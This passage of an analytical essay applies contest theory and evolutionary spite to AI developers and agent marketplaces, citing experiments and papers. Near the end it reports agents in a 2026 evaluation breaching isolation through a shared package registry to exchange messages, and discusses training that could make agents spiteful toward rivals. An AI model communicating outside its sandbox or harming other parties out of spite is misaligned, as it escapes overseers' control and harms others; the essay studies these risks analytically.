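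Patel and colleagues also object to calling such behaviour spite. They call it selfish because the animal that takes more land ends up with more surviving offspring. For an AI lineage, the counterpart of offspring is copies, not money. A strategy that spreads by giving up some profit would be selfish by this definition, although it is spiteful in Schaffer's sense. The predicted spending is the same under either definition.

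The cancellation depends on random pairing. With five lineages, spending falls below the Nash level of 25 each if copies of the same lineage meet in more than a fifth of their contests. This could happen if one model dominated a particular kind of trade. A marketplace that always matched agents from different developers would raise spending to 31.3.

Agents can show restraint towards their copies without recognising them. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, assume that individuals can't recognise their relatives, and still find that frequent meetings between carriers of the same trait favour behaviour that works well when everyone adopts it. Their model covers traits that spread by imitation as well as by inheritance. Individuals in the same group also compete to be copied, which has the opposite effect. If owners mostly copied agents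 from their own marketplace, this local competition could undo some of the restraint between copies.

Copies can also be on the same side. *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) studies contests between two teams in which each member decides how much to contribute. Suppose each team has two agents and each member of the winning team receives 100. At the ESS each agent contributes 16.7, so the four spend 66.7 in total. Self-interested agents would contribute 12.5 each, so ESS spending is again N/(N − 1) times the self-interested level, with N = 4. An agent that contributes more also helps its teammate win, and the teammate, having contributed less, finishes ahead of it.

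If a developer instead keeps or abandons each team as a unit, according to what the team earned, an agent gains nothing by finishing ahead of its teammate. Selection then compares only the two teams, which compete for a combined prize of 200 and together spend all of it at the ESS. That is three times what the same four agents spend when selection acts on each of them separately.

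## How winner-take-most competition matters

Most of the examples so far have set r, the decisiveness of the contest, at 1, so that a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With real buyers, a small lead often matters more than that. A company that needs one AI model for a job may choose the best one, and the developer of a close second then earns nothing from that customer.

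Suppose one contestant spends 60 and its only rival spends 50, so it outspends the rival by 20%.

| r | Bigger spender wins | Rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 13.9% |
| Infinite | 100% | 0% |

Doubling r doubles the gain from an extra dollar, so contestants have to spend twice as much before that gain falls back to one dollar. Total spending at the ESS therefore rises in proportion to r when all the contestants belong to one pool. The rise ends at r = n/(n − 1), because above that a contestant can get ahead by spending nothing. For a $100 prize, total spending at that limit is $200 with two contestants and $125 with five.

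### When no fixed amount is stable

With five contestants, a prize of 100 and r = 2, the formula rV/n gives spending of 40 each. Each contestant gets back 20, for a net loss of 20. If one of them spends nothing, it loses nothing, while the other four get back 25 each and lose 15. Spending nothing is now the most successful strategy, and others will copy it.

Sano argues that copying the top earner would still keep spending at rV/n for any r up to n, which with five contestants could mean a total of 500. This seems doubtful when r is above n/(n − 1), because one contestant can upset that level by trying zero spending. If the four losing contestants all copy that choice, total spending falls to zero, and they may then copy any profitable amount that somebody tries next.

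If contestants copy one at a time, they stop dropping out once only two are still spending. Those two gain 10 each, so a third contestant copies them. All three then lose 6.7 each, and one drops out again. Total spending alternates between 80 and 120 and never returns to 200.

A competitor can choose at random how much to spend rather than spend a fixed amount. A rule for choosing this way is called a mixed strategy, and it is stable if no fixed amount does better than the others when everyone else follows it.

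### When the top spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. This is Tullock's contest with r set to infinity. Ireland suggests that races for patents and supply contracts often work this way, since whoever tries hardest or spends most gets everything.

No fixed bid can be stable here. If two contestants both bid 60 for a prize of 100, either can raise its bid to 61 and make 39 while its rival loses 60. If both bid 150, either can raise its bid to 151 and lose 51 while its rival loses 150. A contestant that bids nothing against 150 also finishes ahead, since it loses nothing and its rival loses 50.

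Ireland's solution is a mixed strategy. For contests among n contestants from a pool of N, the probability that a contestant bids x or less is

F(x) = ((N − 1)x/(NV))^(1/(n − 1))

for bids from zero up to NV/(N − 1). With only two contestants and a prize of 100, every bid between 0 and 200 is equally likely. Each contestant bids 100 on average, so together they spend 200, or twice the prize. Self-interested contestants would choose evenly between 0 and 100 and spend 100 in total.

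A contestant that always bids 120 against this strategy wins 60% of the time, so on average it recovers 60 of its bid and loses the other 60. Its rival pays 100 on average and wins 40% of the time, so it also loses an average of 60. The two tie at every fixed bid up to 200. A contestant that bids 250 always wins, but it loses 150 while its rival loses an average of 100.

When five contestants form the whole pool, bids go as high as 125 and average 25, for an average total of 125. The bids are very uneven. A contestant bids less than 8 in half of all contests, but about once in 18 contests it bids more than the prize is worth. All five follow the same strategy, but an observer might conclude from their bids that some firms were barely trying and others were acting irrationally.

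The average total is always N/(N − 1) times the prize, regardless of n. Ireland also lets contests of different sizes share one pool, and finds that a contest between two then has the same average total as a contest among ten. Banning bids above the prize changes how contestants bid but does not change the average total.

Total spending reaches the same limit of N/(N − 1) at r = n/(n − 1), just before fixed amounts stop being stable. According to Leininger, the limit also applies at every higher r. For five rivals in a single pool, average total spending is therefore 125 whether r is 1.25, 3 or infinite. Beyond the threshold, greater decisiveness makes spending less predictable without raising its average.

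### Contests of endurance

The winner of an all-pay auction pays its full bid even if a much lower one would have won. In a war of attrition, both sides stop paying as soon as one gives up. Two companies that sell below cost until one leaves the market are in a war of attrition. So are two AI agents that keep bargaining, at their owners' expense, until one accepts the other's terms.

In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) used this model to study displays, in which animals compete without fighting and the one that continues longer wins. Each contestant decides only how much cost to accept before it quits. No single limit is stable. If everyone quits at a cost of 40, a contestant that quits at 41 wins every time. If everyone has the same limit and it is more than half the value of the prize, the contest costs each of them more than it gains on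 average, so a contestant that quits immediately does better.

In the stable solution, limits vary at random. A contestant has no reason to prefer one limit to another if spending one more dollar brings in a dollar on average. With a prize of 100, this requires the rival to quit with a probability of 1% for each additional dollar spent. This probability stays constant during the contest because money already spent does not affect what the next dollar can achieve. The two sides together spend 100 on average, so neither expects to gain anything.

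Maynard Smith explains that an animal can gain nothing overall from its contests without starving, because the prize is only the difference between winning and losing. For a bird contesting a territory, the prize is how much better that territory is than the next one available. A developer that loses one group of customers may likewise find others, in which case the prize is smaller than the revenue from that group.

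He also argues that selection works against revealing how long one intends to continue, so contestants should display with the same intensity until they quit. He cites observations of Siamese fighting fish in which eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end. If companies follow the same pattern, a rival's spending gives little warning that the rival is about to leave the market.

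### A small pool makes quitting rarer

Maynard Smith's solution depends on an infinite population. The economist John Riley showed in 1979 that this solution is only weakly stable, and that a strategy can pass the original test for evolutionary stability but fail in a finite population.

Suppose ten contestants meet in random pairs, each pair competes for a $100 prize, and nine of the contestants quit at the standard rate of 1% per dollar spent. The tenth never quits. It wins every contest at an average cost of $100, so it breaks even on average. Its rival also pays $100 on average but wins nothing. Each of the nine has a one-in-nine chance of being that rival and otherwise breaks even on average, so they lose about $11.10 on average and do worse than the contestant that never quits.

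None of the works cited here gives the finite-population solution, but it follows from applying Schaffer's test to the same payoffs. Each contest is again between two contestants from a pool of N. If a contestant holds on for another dollar, its rival has to pay another dollar too. The rival's loss lowers the average payoff of the other N − 1 contestants by 1/(N − 1) dollars, so relative to that average, holding on costs the contestant only 1 − 1/(N − 1) = (N − 2)/(N − 1) dollars.

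Winning improves a contestant's relative payoff by more than the prize, as in Leininger's argument about the stake, and here the improvement is NV/(N − 1). Let h be the probability that the rival quits during the next dollar of cost. The expected gain from holding on equals the cost when

h × NV/(N − 1) = (N − 2)/(N − 1)

so h = (N − 2)/(NV). Since either contestant may quit, the contest ends at a rate of 2h. Each side therefore pays 1/(2h) on average, and the expected total cost is 1/h, or NV/(N − 2).

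With a prize of 100, contests between two contestants have the following average totals.

| Pool size N | All-pay auction | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | No finite limit |
| 3 | 150 | 300 |
| 5 | 125 | 166.7 |
| 10 | 111.1 | 125 |
| 100 | 101.0 | 102.0 |

In a pool of three, the two sides together spend three times the value of the prize, and each loses 100 on average. In a pool of ten, each loses 12.5. In a pool of two, the costs cancel out, because every dollar a contestant spends on holding out also costs the only rival it is compared with a dollar. Only winning then matters, so h is zero and neither side quits before its money runs out.

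At these quitting rates, a single contestant that switches to a fixed limit earns exactly as much as the others do on average, so the rates pass Schaffer's test only by a tie. But if a second contestant adopts the same limit, both earn less than the rest, so the new strategy does not take over.

The cancellation requires both companies to pay at the same rate. If one company loses a dollar a month while its rival loses two, delay improves the first company's relative position, even if it eventually quits. In a pool of two, the company with lower costs would then have a reason to prolong a contest it did not expect to win.

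### Why the shortcut for other contests fails here

Leininger reaches a different answer for the second-price all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With two bidders this is a war of attrition, since the winner pays only what the loser was willing to spend. He applies his usual shortcut, replacing the prize V in the Nash solution with the stake nV/(n − 1). For two contestants and a prize of 100, this halves the quitting rate to 0.5% per dollar and gives average total spending of 200.

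The shortcut treats the rivals' spending as a constant. That is correct for an ordinary all-pay auction, where each contestant pays its own bid and cannot change what the others pay. The shortcut gives the same solution there as Ireland's method does when N = n. But in a war of attrition, a contestant that holds on longer makes its rival spend more.

The proposed solution therefore fails Schaffer's test. Against a rival that quits at a rate of 0.5% per dollar, a contestant that never quits always wins. Each pays 200 on average, so the winner loses 100 after collecting the prize of 100, while the rival loses 200. Others would copy the winner because it finishes 100 ahead. Leininger's conclusion that spending at an ESS cannot exceed the stake also fails here, because the stake with two contestants is 200 and spending has no limit.

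### How rivals can avoid a long fight

A visible difference between contestants can prevent a war of attrition. Maynard Smith gives the example of animals that always give way to whichever arrived first, although arriving first does not make an animal any better at holding out. The custom is stable if the first arrival, when challenged, would hold out so long that the challenger would lose more by outlasting it than the prize was worth.

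The first arrival must make a larger threat when the pool is smaller. Schaffer's test implies that it must be prepared to spend more than NV/(N − 2), which for a prize of V = 100 is 125 in a pool of N = 10 and 300 in a pool of N = 3. In a pool of two, no threat is large enough, because a challenger that outlasts the first arrival always finishes ahead of it, however much both spend.

Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, study contestants that know how much they value the prize but not how much their rival does. If the two come from groups that others can tell apart, there is a continuous range of equilibria. In most of them one group is more stubborn than the other, though the groups need not differ in strength or need. For example, when valuations are spread evenly, there is an equilibrium in which half of the stubborn group would still be holding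 on when nine-tenths of the other group would have quit.

Economists have used similar models for research teams racing for a patent and for firms deciding when to leave an industry. An established AI developer and a newcomer could settle into a pattern where the newcomer usually gives way early. But this result applies to self-interested contestants, and it is fragile. If there is some chance that a contestant will never give in, only one equilibrium remains, and in it the two groups behave alike when they have the same range of valuations.

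### How decisive is AI competition?

In principle, r is easy to measure. If one developer spends 20% more than another and wins 9.5% more customers, r is 0.5. If it wins 44% more, r is 2. Measuring r is harder in practice because many customers are not choosing a supplier at any given time, and their earlier choices obscure how decisive the current contest is.

Suppose two developers have 100 customers each, and 10 of each developer's customers reconsider their choice this year. One developer outspends the other by 20% and wins 12 of those 20 customers. It now has 102 customers and its rival has 98. Calculating r from these totals gives about 0.2, although r was about 2.2 among the customers who were choosing. The prize was also only 20 customers instead of 200. Easier switching would therefore raise predicted spending by enlarging the prize, even if r stayed the same.

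Many of Anthropic's customers can leave easily, according to Kahn, so rivals could win a good deal of its business at any time. But customers may stay even when a rival's model is slightly better, because a company that has built its software around one model has to test and adjust that software before it can switch.

A narrow gap between the leading models also does not show how decisive the competition is. Decisiveness, r, depends both on how much a model improves when its developer spends more and on how many customers respond to the improvement. Suppose spending 20% more makes a model 2% better on tests. If 52% of customers then choose it over its only rival, r is about 0.5. If 59% do, r is 2, even though the gap between the models is the same. A narrow gap may also mean only that the developers spent similar amounts, in which case it would not be evidence about r.

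Shares of users have a similar weakness. A company that already runs a popular search engine or office program can use it to offer its AI model to people who never compared that model with another. Anyone applying Tullock's formula would wrongly attribute those users to the company's spending on AI.

Customers that use several suppliers probably make the market less decisive overall than individual sales are. A company may send each task to whichever model does it best, so each task is a contest with one winner. But if different models are best at different tasks, each supplier still gets some of the work, and a small improvement in one model wins its supplier only tasks on which the models were nearly equal.

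The AI agents that Staufer and colleagues documented rely mainly on three model families, so no single supplier has taken the whole market. This is evidence against a contest that one developer wins permanently. The contest could still be very decisive if it restarts with each generation of models, because under a mixed strategy different developers would win at different times.

These facts are compatible with values of r above or below 1, so they don't establish whether overdissipation would occur. Ignoring entry costs, five developers competing in a single pool for a prize of 100 would spend a total of 80 at r = 0.8 and 125 at any r of 1.25 or more.

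The designer of a marketplace for AI agents can choose how decisive the competition is. The bidding game of Yao and colleagues used r = 1. If the operator instead gave the whole prize to the highest bidder and still charged the losers, the game would become an all-pay auction. For two agents compared only with each other, predicted total spending would rise from 100% to 200% of the prize.

Rules that let agents hold out against each other could be even more expensive. Suppose a developer has two versions of a bargaining agent face each other repeatedly, with both paying for computing time until one gives in, and keeps the version that finishes ahead. Because the pool contains only two versions, the model predicts that selection will favour agents that never give in. Each contest would then last until an agent reached a budget or time limit set by someone else.

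## What happens when rivals can see each other's success

A strategy can spread by copying only if others can see it succeeding. The theorems assume that everyone in the pool knows what everyone else spent and earned. Real competitors usually know only part of this, and experiments suggest that what they can see affects how much they spend. In some contests people spent more when they could see their rivals' results, and in others they spent much less.

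### Copying, calculating and luck

As in the example with two contestants, the biggest spender in a share contest with r = 1 makes the largest profit as long as total spending is below the prize. If three contestants spend 10, 20 and 30 on a prize of 100, their profits are 6.7, 13.3 and 20.

If the others copy the top earner, all three spend 30 and keep 3.3 each. When one of them then tries 35, it keeps 1.8 and the others keep 1.6, so they copy it again. Total spending is now 105, more than the prize, so the smallest spender does best. If one contestant cuts its spending to 32, it loses 0.6 while the others lose 0.7, so they copy it and the total falls to 96.

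Contestants can also use the same information to calculate what economists call the best response, the amount that would earn them the most if their rivals repeated what they spent last time. If the rivals together spent Y, the best response is √(VY) − Y. Three contestants that start by spending 10, 20 and 30 have best responses of 20.7, 23.2 and 24.8, and within a few rounds each spends about 22.2, the Nash amount. Their total spending is then 66.7, compared with about 100 when contestants copy instead.

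Copying works differently in a lottery contest, because the top earner is whoever won. If three contestants spend 10, 20 and 30, their chances of winning are one sixth, one third and one half. The winner's expected spending is therefore 23.3, so if everyone copies the winner, average spending rises from 20 to an expected 23.3. In general, the expected rise is the variance of the contestants' spending divided by their average spending.

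This drift does not reverse when total spending exceeds the value of the prize. If three contestants spend 80 each on a prize of 100, the winner makes 20 and the other two lose 80 each, so the winner still looks worth copying. Sano doubts that anyone would copy a loser, but here the contestant being copied has made money. However, the drift is fast only while contestants spend very different amounts. When they spend 28, 30 and 32, the expected rise is about 0.09.

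If contestants compared their average payoffs over hundreds of rounds, luck would cancel out. A lottery contest has the same average payoffs as a share contest, so they would again end up spending about 100 in total.

### An experiment with 60 rounds

In *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) tested these predictions on 123 students in Nottingham. The students played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds. In every round, each student received 1,000 points and could spend any number of them competing for a prize of 1,000 points. Half of the sessions used a share contest and half used a lottery contest.

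The experiment also varied what students saw after each round. Some saw only their own spending and earnings. Others also saw what each of their two rivals had spent and earned, although the screen did not show which rival was which from one round to the next. The Nash prediction for total spending was 66.7% of the prize in every version.

| Contest | Students saw | Total spending, rounds 1–30 | Total spending, rounds 31–60 | Students losing money, rounds 31–60 |
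|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Own results | 84% of prize | 66% | 0% |
| Share | Everyone's results | 88% | 79% | 12% |
| Lottery | Own results | 115% | 111% | 70% |
| Lottery | Everyone's results | 92% | 75% | 27% |

In the share contests, students who saw only their own results ended up spending almost exactly the Nash level, while those who also saw their rivals' results ended up about 20% above it. In the lottery contests, seeing rivals' results cut later spending from 67% to 13% above the Nash level. Most of the lottery students who didn't see them would have earned more by spending nothing, and they kept losing money for all 60 rounds.

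For share contests, this supports the theory of copying, although students copied much less than the theory assumes. If they had only copied the top earner, total spending would have reached 100% of the prize instead of 79%. Fallucchi and colleagues estimated that, in the later rounds of the share contest with full information, students moved their spending each round about halfway towards their best response and a tenth of the way towards the top earner's spending.

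The theory of copying, on its own, predicts that seeing the winner's spending would raise spending in lottery contests. Students did copy winners to some extent, but total spending fell, probably because information about rivals also helps people calculate. In a share contest, students who saw only their own results could already work out what their rivals had spent in total. If a student spent 300 points and received 40% of the prize, the other two must have spent 450 together. In a lottery contest, a student who spent 300 points and lost learned almost nothing about the others' spending. Full information therefore made both copying and calculating possible in the lottery contest, and the students relied more on calculating.

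High spending is weak evidence of copying, because the students who spent the most were in the one version where they could neither copy the top earner nor calculate a best response.

### When contestants can hide their spending

Fallucchi and colleagues then let 30 more students in lottery contests choose whether to spend publicly or privately. Both kinds of spending had the same effect on the chance of winning. Rivals could see who had won and how much everyone had spent publicly, but not how much they had spent privately.

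The students hid about 70% of their spending in the first half of the experiment and 88% in the second. In the last 30 rounds, total spending was 120% of the prize, roughly the same as when students could see only their own results. In groups with full information, it was 75%. The students would probably all have done better if everyone had spent openly. In a market experiment that Fallucchi and colleagues cite, sellers paid to hide their offers from other sellers.

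Contestants seem to overspend most when they keep meeting the same rivals and can't see those rivals' results. In *Reputational Concerns in Repeated Rent Seeking Contests*, Fallucchi and Renner (2016) used lottery contests to compare fixed groups with groups that changed every round. The fixed groups appear to be the ones from the earlier experiment, since the averages are identical, so only the changing groups add new evidence. When students saw everyone's results, keeping the groups fixed made no significant difference. When they saw only their own, fixed groups spent an average of 113% of the prize over the 60 rounds, and changing groups spent 92%. Spending in the changing groups also fell over time and settled just above the Nash level.

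Fallucchi and Renner think that students in fixed groups were trying to catch up. A student who always meets the same two rivals knows that winning less than a third of the time means falling behind. After three losses in a row, students in fixed groups without information about rivals raised their spending by 6.6% of the prize on average, compared with 3.5% in changing groups. If this explanation is right, contestants can spend heavily because they care about relative success, even when they can't see anyone to copy. But the experiment did not measure the students' motives, so this is only an interpretation.

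### Experiments that found no effect

Mago, Samak and Sheremeta (2016), in *Facing Your Opponents*, also compared contests with and without information about rivals' effort. The information made contestants behave more alike but did not change their total effort. Fallucchi and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, report that groups of four in lottery contests spent 194% of the Nash amount without the information and 189% with it.

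The results may conflict only because the experiments differed in length. Mago and colleagues ran 20 rounds, while the Nottingham experiment ran 60. In the first 20 Nottingham rounds, information had no statistically significant effect in lottery contests either, and groups with full information were still spending 150% of the Nash amount.

Studies of other games also suggest that the effect builds up with experience. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* pools many experiments in which people contribute to a common fund or a few producers share a market. In both kinds of game, players cooperated less when they could see what each person had earned. Copying the most successful player would produce this result, since the least cooperative player usually earns the most. But the information made no difference in the first round, when players knew they would receive it but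 had not yet seen any. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) found in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* that even information about a player's own payoffs made competitors less cooperative in the long run, after they had replaced the simple rules they started with.

Contestants may also learn about each other before a contest is over. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) studied an all-pay auction in which two players bid, learned something about each other's bids and then bid again. The players were 180 students, who played five rounds under each of four feedback rules. Depending on the rule, they learned their opponent's exact bid, whether it was higher than their own, or whether it had reached one of two thresholds.

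Total bids were between 7% and 9% above the value of the prize under all four rules, although in theory they should equal it, with no significant difference between the rules. Students who had bid more in the first stage were less likely to stop, even though money already spent should not matter. We can learn little about copying from this experiment, because everyone saw both players' exact bids at the end of every round, whichever rule applied.

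The 7% to 9% figure is about what Ireland's formula for an all-pay auction would predict. Goel and colleagues matched students at random within sessions of 10 to 20 people. If the pool is a session of N students, the formula predicts total spending of N/(N − 1) times the prize, or 5% to 11% more than the prize. The match may well be a coincidence, because people overbid in many contest experiments and these students saw only their own opponents' results.

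Best response predicts that a contestant will almost give up when a rival spends an extremely large amount. In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), pairs of contestants met for 20 rounds, and often both sides instead kept their effort very high, in episodes that the study compares to feuds. A contestant who sees a rival's spending therefore won't necessarily spend less.

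Spending can reach the ESS even when contestants can't see individual results, if somebody else does the selecting. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, players saw only the average spending and earnings of the other three, so they could not copy the top earner, but selection still brought spending to the ESS.

### Turning visibility into a pool size

Ireland offers a way to include partial visibility in the formulas. Let w be the weight that a contestant's direct rivals carry when people judge how well it is doing. The rest of the weight goes to contestants elsewhere, which its spending does not affect. The contest then works as if the pool had

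N = 1 + (n − 1)/w

members, however many there really are. If only the direct rivals count, w is 1 and N equals n. If w is close to zero, N is very large and spending is close to the Nash level.

For a prize of 100 and r = 1, predicted total spending is as follows.

| Weight on direct rivals | Total with two contestants | Total with five contestants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 90 |
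| 0.25 | 62.5 | 85 |
| Close to 0 | 50 | 80 |

Suppose people judge each of two developers half against the other and half against software companies in unrelated markets. Then N is 3 and the two developers spend 75 in total. With five developers, the same change in weight lowers total spending only from 100 to 90. In the model, then, whom developers are compared with matters most when there are few rivals.

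Comparisons with the past have a similar effect. If people also consider results from before anyone changed strategy, with weight D relative to current results, N becomes n + D(n − 1). With two contestants and D = 0.5, N is 2.5 and total spending is 83.3. A company whose board compares its profit with both last year's and its rival's would therefore spend less than one whose board looks only at the rival's.

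The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate w from spending, which allows a rough comparison between experiments. In the later rounds of the Nottingham share contests, students who saw everyone's results spent as if w were about 0.38, which corresponds to a pool of about six. Those who saw only their own results spent as if w were zero. The players under selection in Duffy and colleagues' experiment spent as if w were 1, and players in the lottery contest without information about rivals spent as if it were 1.33. No pool can produce a w above 1, so selection on relative success cannot by itself explain spending as high as in the lottery contest.

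### What AI companies can see of each other

These experiments involved students spending small sums, so applying them to AI companies takes some guesswork. It helps to ask separately what rivals can see of a company's success and of its costs.

Success is fairly easy to see. Public leaderboards rank models by test scores or users' votes, and companies often announce their user numbers when those are good. Revenue is less visible until a company goes public and has to report it regularly. Costs are even harder to see. Rivals may hear about a large data centre deal, but they usually don't know how much computing went into a particular model, how many training runs failed or how far a price is below cost.

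A developer that sees its rivals' market shares but not their profits may copy the wrong one. Suppose three developers spend 30, 40 and 50 and split customers worth 100 in proportion to their spending. The developer that spent 50 gets the largest share, 41.7%, but makes the largest loss, 8.3. The one that spent 30 gets 25% and loses only 5. If the developers could see each other's profits, they would copy the smallest spender, and total spending would fall to 90. If they looked at user counts instead, they would copy the biggest spender, as far as its spending was visible, and the total would rise to 150. In a share contest, copying stops raising total spending at the value of the prize only if developers can see who is losing money.

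Leaderboards create conditions close to those in which students hid their spending. Everyone can see who came first, few can see how much the winner spent, and the same companies compete again with each new generation of models. In the experiment, total spending stayed above the prize under these conditions. Unlike the students, companies have to raise money from investors, who can ask to see the accounts and may refuse to fund another round.

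A share prospectus gives rivals much more information about costs. Anthropic's, for example, disclosed its commitments to pay for cloud computing. Whether such disclosure raises or lowers spending should depend on what rivals could already work out. Students in a share contest could infer their rivals' total spending because they knew the exact formula. An AI developer does not know how decisive its market is or exactly what customers are worth, so even in a share contest, a rival's accounts might help it calculate how much to spend as well as copy what the rival does.

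### Shares or lotteries?

A market with many small customers is close to a share contest because luck averages out. If a developer has a 50% chance of winning each of 10,000 equal customers who choose independently, it will win between 49% and 51% of them about 95% of the time. With only four large contracts at the same odds, it has a one in eight chance of winning all or none of them. Consumer subscriptions are therefore more like a share contest, while a large government contract or a race to a research breakthrough is more like a lottery.

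But customers often don't choose independently. If thousands of companies read the same leaderboard, or try a new model in the same week because everyone is talking about it, one lucky release may win most of them at once. The market then resembles a lottery contest despite its many customers, and rivals may copy a developer that was mostly lucky.

The operator of a marketplace for AI agents can decide both what kind of contest the agents enter and what they see of their rivals. If agents and their owners reacted as the Nottingham students did, publishing every agent's bid and earnings would raise spending in a share contest, such as the bidding game of Yao and colleagues, but lower it in a marketplace where one seller wins each sale.

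Spending also depends on how much time rivals have had to learn. Agents could play 60 rounds in an afternoon, but the leading AI companies have played far fewer if a round is a yearly budget or a new generation of models. The early rounds of the experiments may therefore describe these companies better, and in those rounds students usually spent well above the Nash level, whatever they could see.

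## Whether AI developers and markets select on relative or absolute success

The theorems assume that a strategy spreads when it earns more than its rivals do. An obvious objection is that the people who run the AI industry want to make money rather than beat their rivals. Owners keep the agents that earn the most, investors back the companies they expect to make a profit, and neither gains anything from a rival's losses. If people copy whatever makes money, spite should disappear and spending should fall to the Nash level.

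### The same agent under two tests

In Leininger's example, two contestants compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending (r = 1). If the prize is 100, a contestant that tries to end up ahead of its rival keeps about 22 on average after spending, while a rival that tries to maximize its own payoff keeps about 11. If the first contestant had also tried to maximize its own payoff, each would have kept 25.

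| | Its rival wants money | Its rival wants to win |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wants money | 25 | 11.1 |
| Agent wants to win | 22.2 | 0 |

An agent earns more if it aims to make money than if it aims to win, whatever its rival's goal. A developer who tested both kinds of agent against the same opponents and kept the higher earner would therefore keep the one that aims to make money. If the developer instead had the two play each other, the agent that aims to win would earn 22.2 and the other 11.1, so the developer would keep the one that aims to win.

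Both developers select agents by how much money they earn. Keeping the agent that earned the most rewards relative success if the agents have been playing each other, and absolute success otherwise. The objection therefore holds only if owners compare an agent with others it had no chance to harm.

In a large population, selection on relative success mostly favors the same behavior as selection on absolute success. Leininger proves that when pairs meet at random in an infinite population, self-interest is the only stable preference. In his figures, the advantage of wanting to win disappears quickly as the pool grows. When one agent in a pool of four wants to win and the rest want money, that agent keeps 22.2 and the others keep 20.4 on average. In a pool of six it ties with the others, and in a pool of ten it falls behind their average of 23.5.

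Selection on an agent's own earnings is much worse at removing mild spite. Suppose an agent values each dollar its rival loses at 20 cents. According to Leininger's formulas, it spends 29.8 against a rival that wants only money. Its own profit falls from 25 to 24.8, and its rival's falls from 25 to 20.7. In a lottery contest, where an agent's profit is 100 higher if it wins than if it loses, an owner would need hundreds of thousands of contests to detect a difference of 0.2. If an agent became slightly spiteful for some other reason, its owner might never notice the lost profit.

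### Training

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model absolute selection among AI agents. Each copy of an agent either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it, and the environment rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that takes the rewarded action produces a fixed number of new copies and the others produce none, so no copy gains from another's failure. Brennan and colleagues argue that selection of this kind already happens, for instance when a training loop carries forward the instances that earned a reward.

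Much of AI training selects on absolute success. A model that answers a maths question or repairs a program has no rival to hurt. Some training methods score each attempt against the average of other attempts at the same problem, which is a relative test. But attempts that run separately can't interfere with each other, so a model still gains nothing from spite.

However, the separation can fail. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that placed about 1,200 agents in isolated computing environments. The agents discovered a package registry they could all reach and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. An independent investigation documented some agents helping others with no benefit to themselves. Agents could presumably use such a channel to harm each other too.

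Players in a tournament can hurt the opponents they are trying to outrank. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, which covers tournaments where people submit strategies for games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the organisers rank them. In one hypothetical case, a player sometimes gets a chance to secretly make its opponent lose 100 points, at no loss to itself. A player that only wanted points would have no reason to take that chance, but one that wanted a high rank always would, and would even give up a few of its own points to do so.

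Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Each strategy plays only against strategies in the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own group, so it never competes for rank with a strategy it has played.

The remedy should also work in Tullock's contest. If four agents all play each other for prizes of 100 with r = 1, the pool formula predicts that each will spend 33.3. With two groups of two, an agent that overspends harms only agents in the other group, which doesn't improve its rank, so spending should fall to the Nash level of 25. But if the developer then merged the two rankings to find the best agent overall, predicted spending would return to 33.3. Oesterheld expects a similar problem with outsiders, who might compare scores across the groups or rerun the tournament with all agents playing each other. The split also makes the results less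 informative because each strategy meets fewer opponents, 20 instead of 39 in a tournament with 40 entrants.

He suspects that spite matters little in the simplest games, where entrants can rarely hurt an opponent without giving up much themselves, and that it matters less as the number of entrants grows. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place and can recognise each other, any loss for one is a gain for the other. The same could be true of a leaderboard of a hundred AI models with two real contenders.

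Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* treats spite as a motive, the desire to frustrate others as an end in itself. Schaffer's spite is a pattern of behaviour that doesn't require this motive. Macé and colleagues think training could produce the motive in several ways. The most direct is to put agents in an environment together and select the one with the highest score. An agent could also learn spite by imitating people, such as negotiators who overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. It might learn to retaliate as a deterrent and then do so even when deterrence is pointless. Spite can also benefit an agent because others give way to one that doesn't mind a damaging fight.

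Suggestions from Macé and colleagues include selecting on absolute performance and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Selecting on absolute performance would no longer directly reward harm, but it wouldn't help when others give way to a spiteful agent, because that agent then earns more money as well as a higher rank. They are also not confident that developers could reduce spite in an AI whose goals had already gone wrong in other ways.

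The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich question whether evolutionary arguments apply to AI in this way. In *The Selfish Machine*, they compare AI development to domestication, in which people with foresight select for traits they want, such as docility, and conclude that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a related distinction in a paper on "evolvable AI" that The Living Library summarises. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection comes from an open environment.

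A breeder can still select on relative success by mistake. In Schaffer's paradox, a company that owned both plants lost all its profit by paying a bonus to whichever manager finished ahead, but it could fix this by changing the bonus. Similarly, a developer that had been selecting agents for beating a rival's agents could switch to selecting for absolute earnings without the rival's consent, because an agent that maximizes its own earnings makes more money than a spiteful one against either kind of opponent. Developers' foresight is therefore a good reason to expect less spite from training, provided that they notice what their tests reward.

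### Customers

Tullock's formula already includes the comparison customers make between products before they buy. When a customer picks one model over another, the winner gets part of the prize and the loser doesn't. Selection by customers is relative only if they also compare what the contestants have left after paying for the contest, which they rarely do. A company that buys a coding model doesn't care whether the developer made a profit on it. Treating the customer's choice as an additional reward for harming rivals would count the same sale twice.

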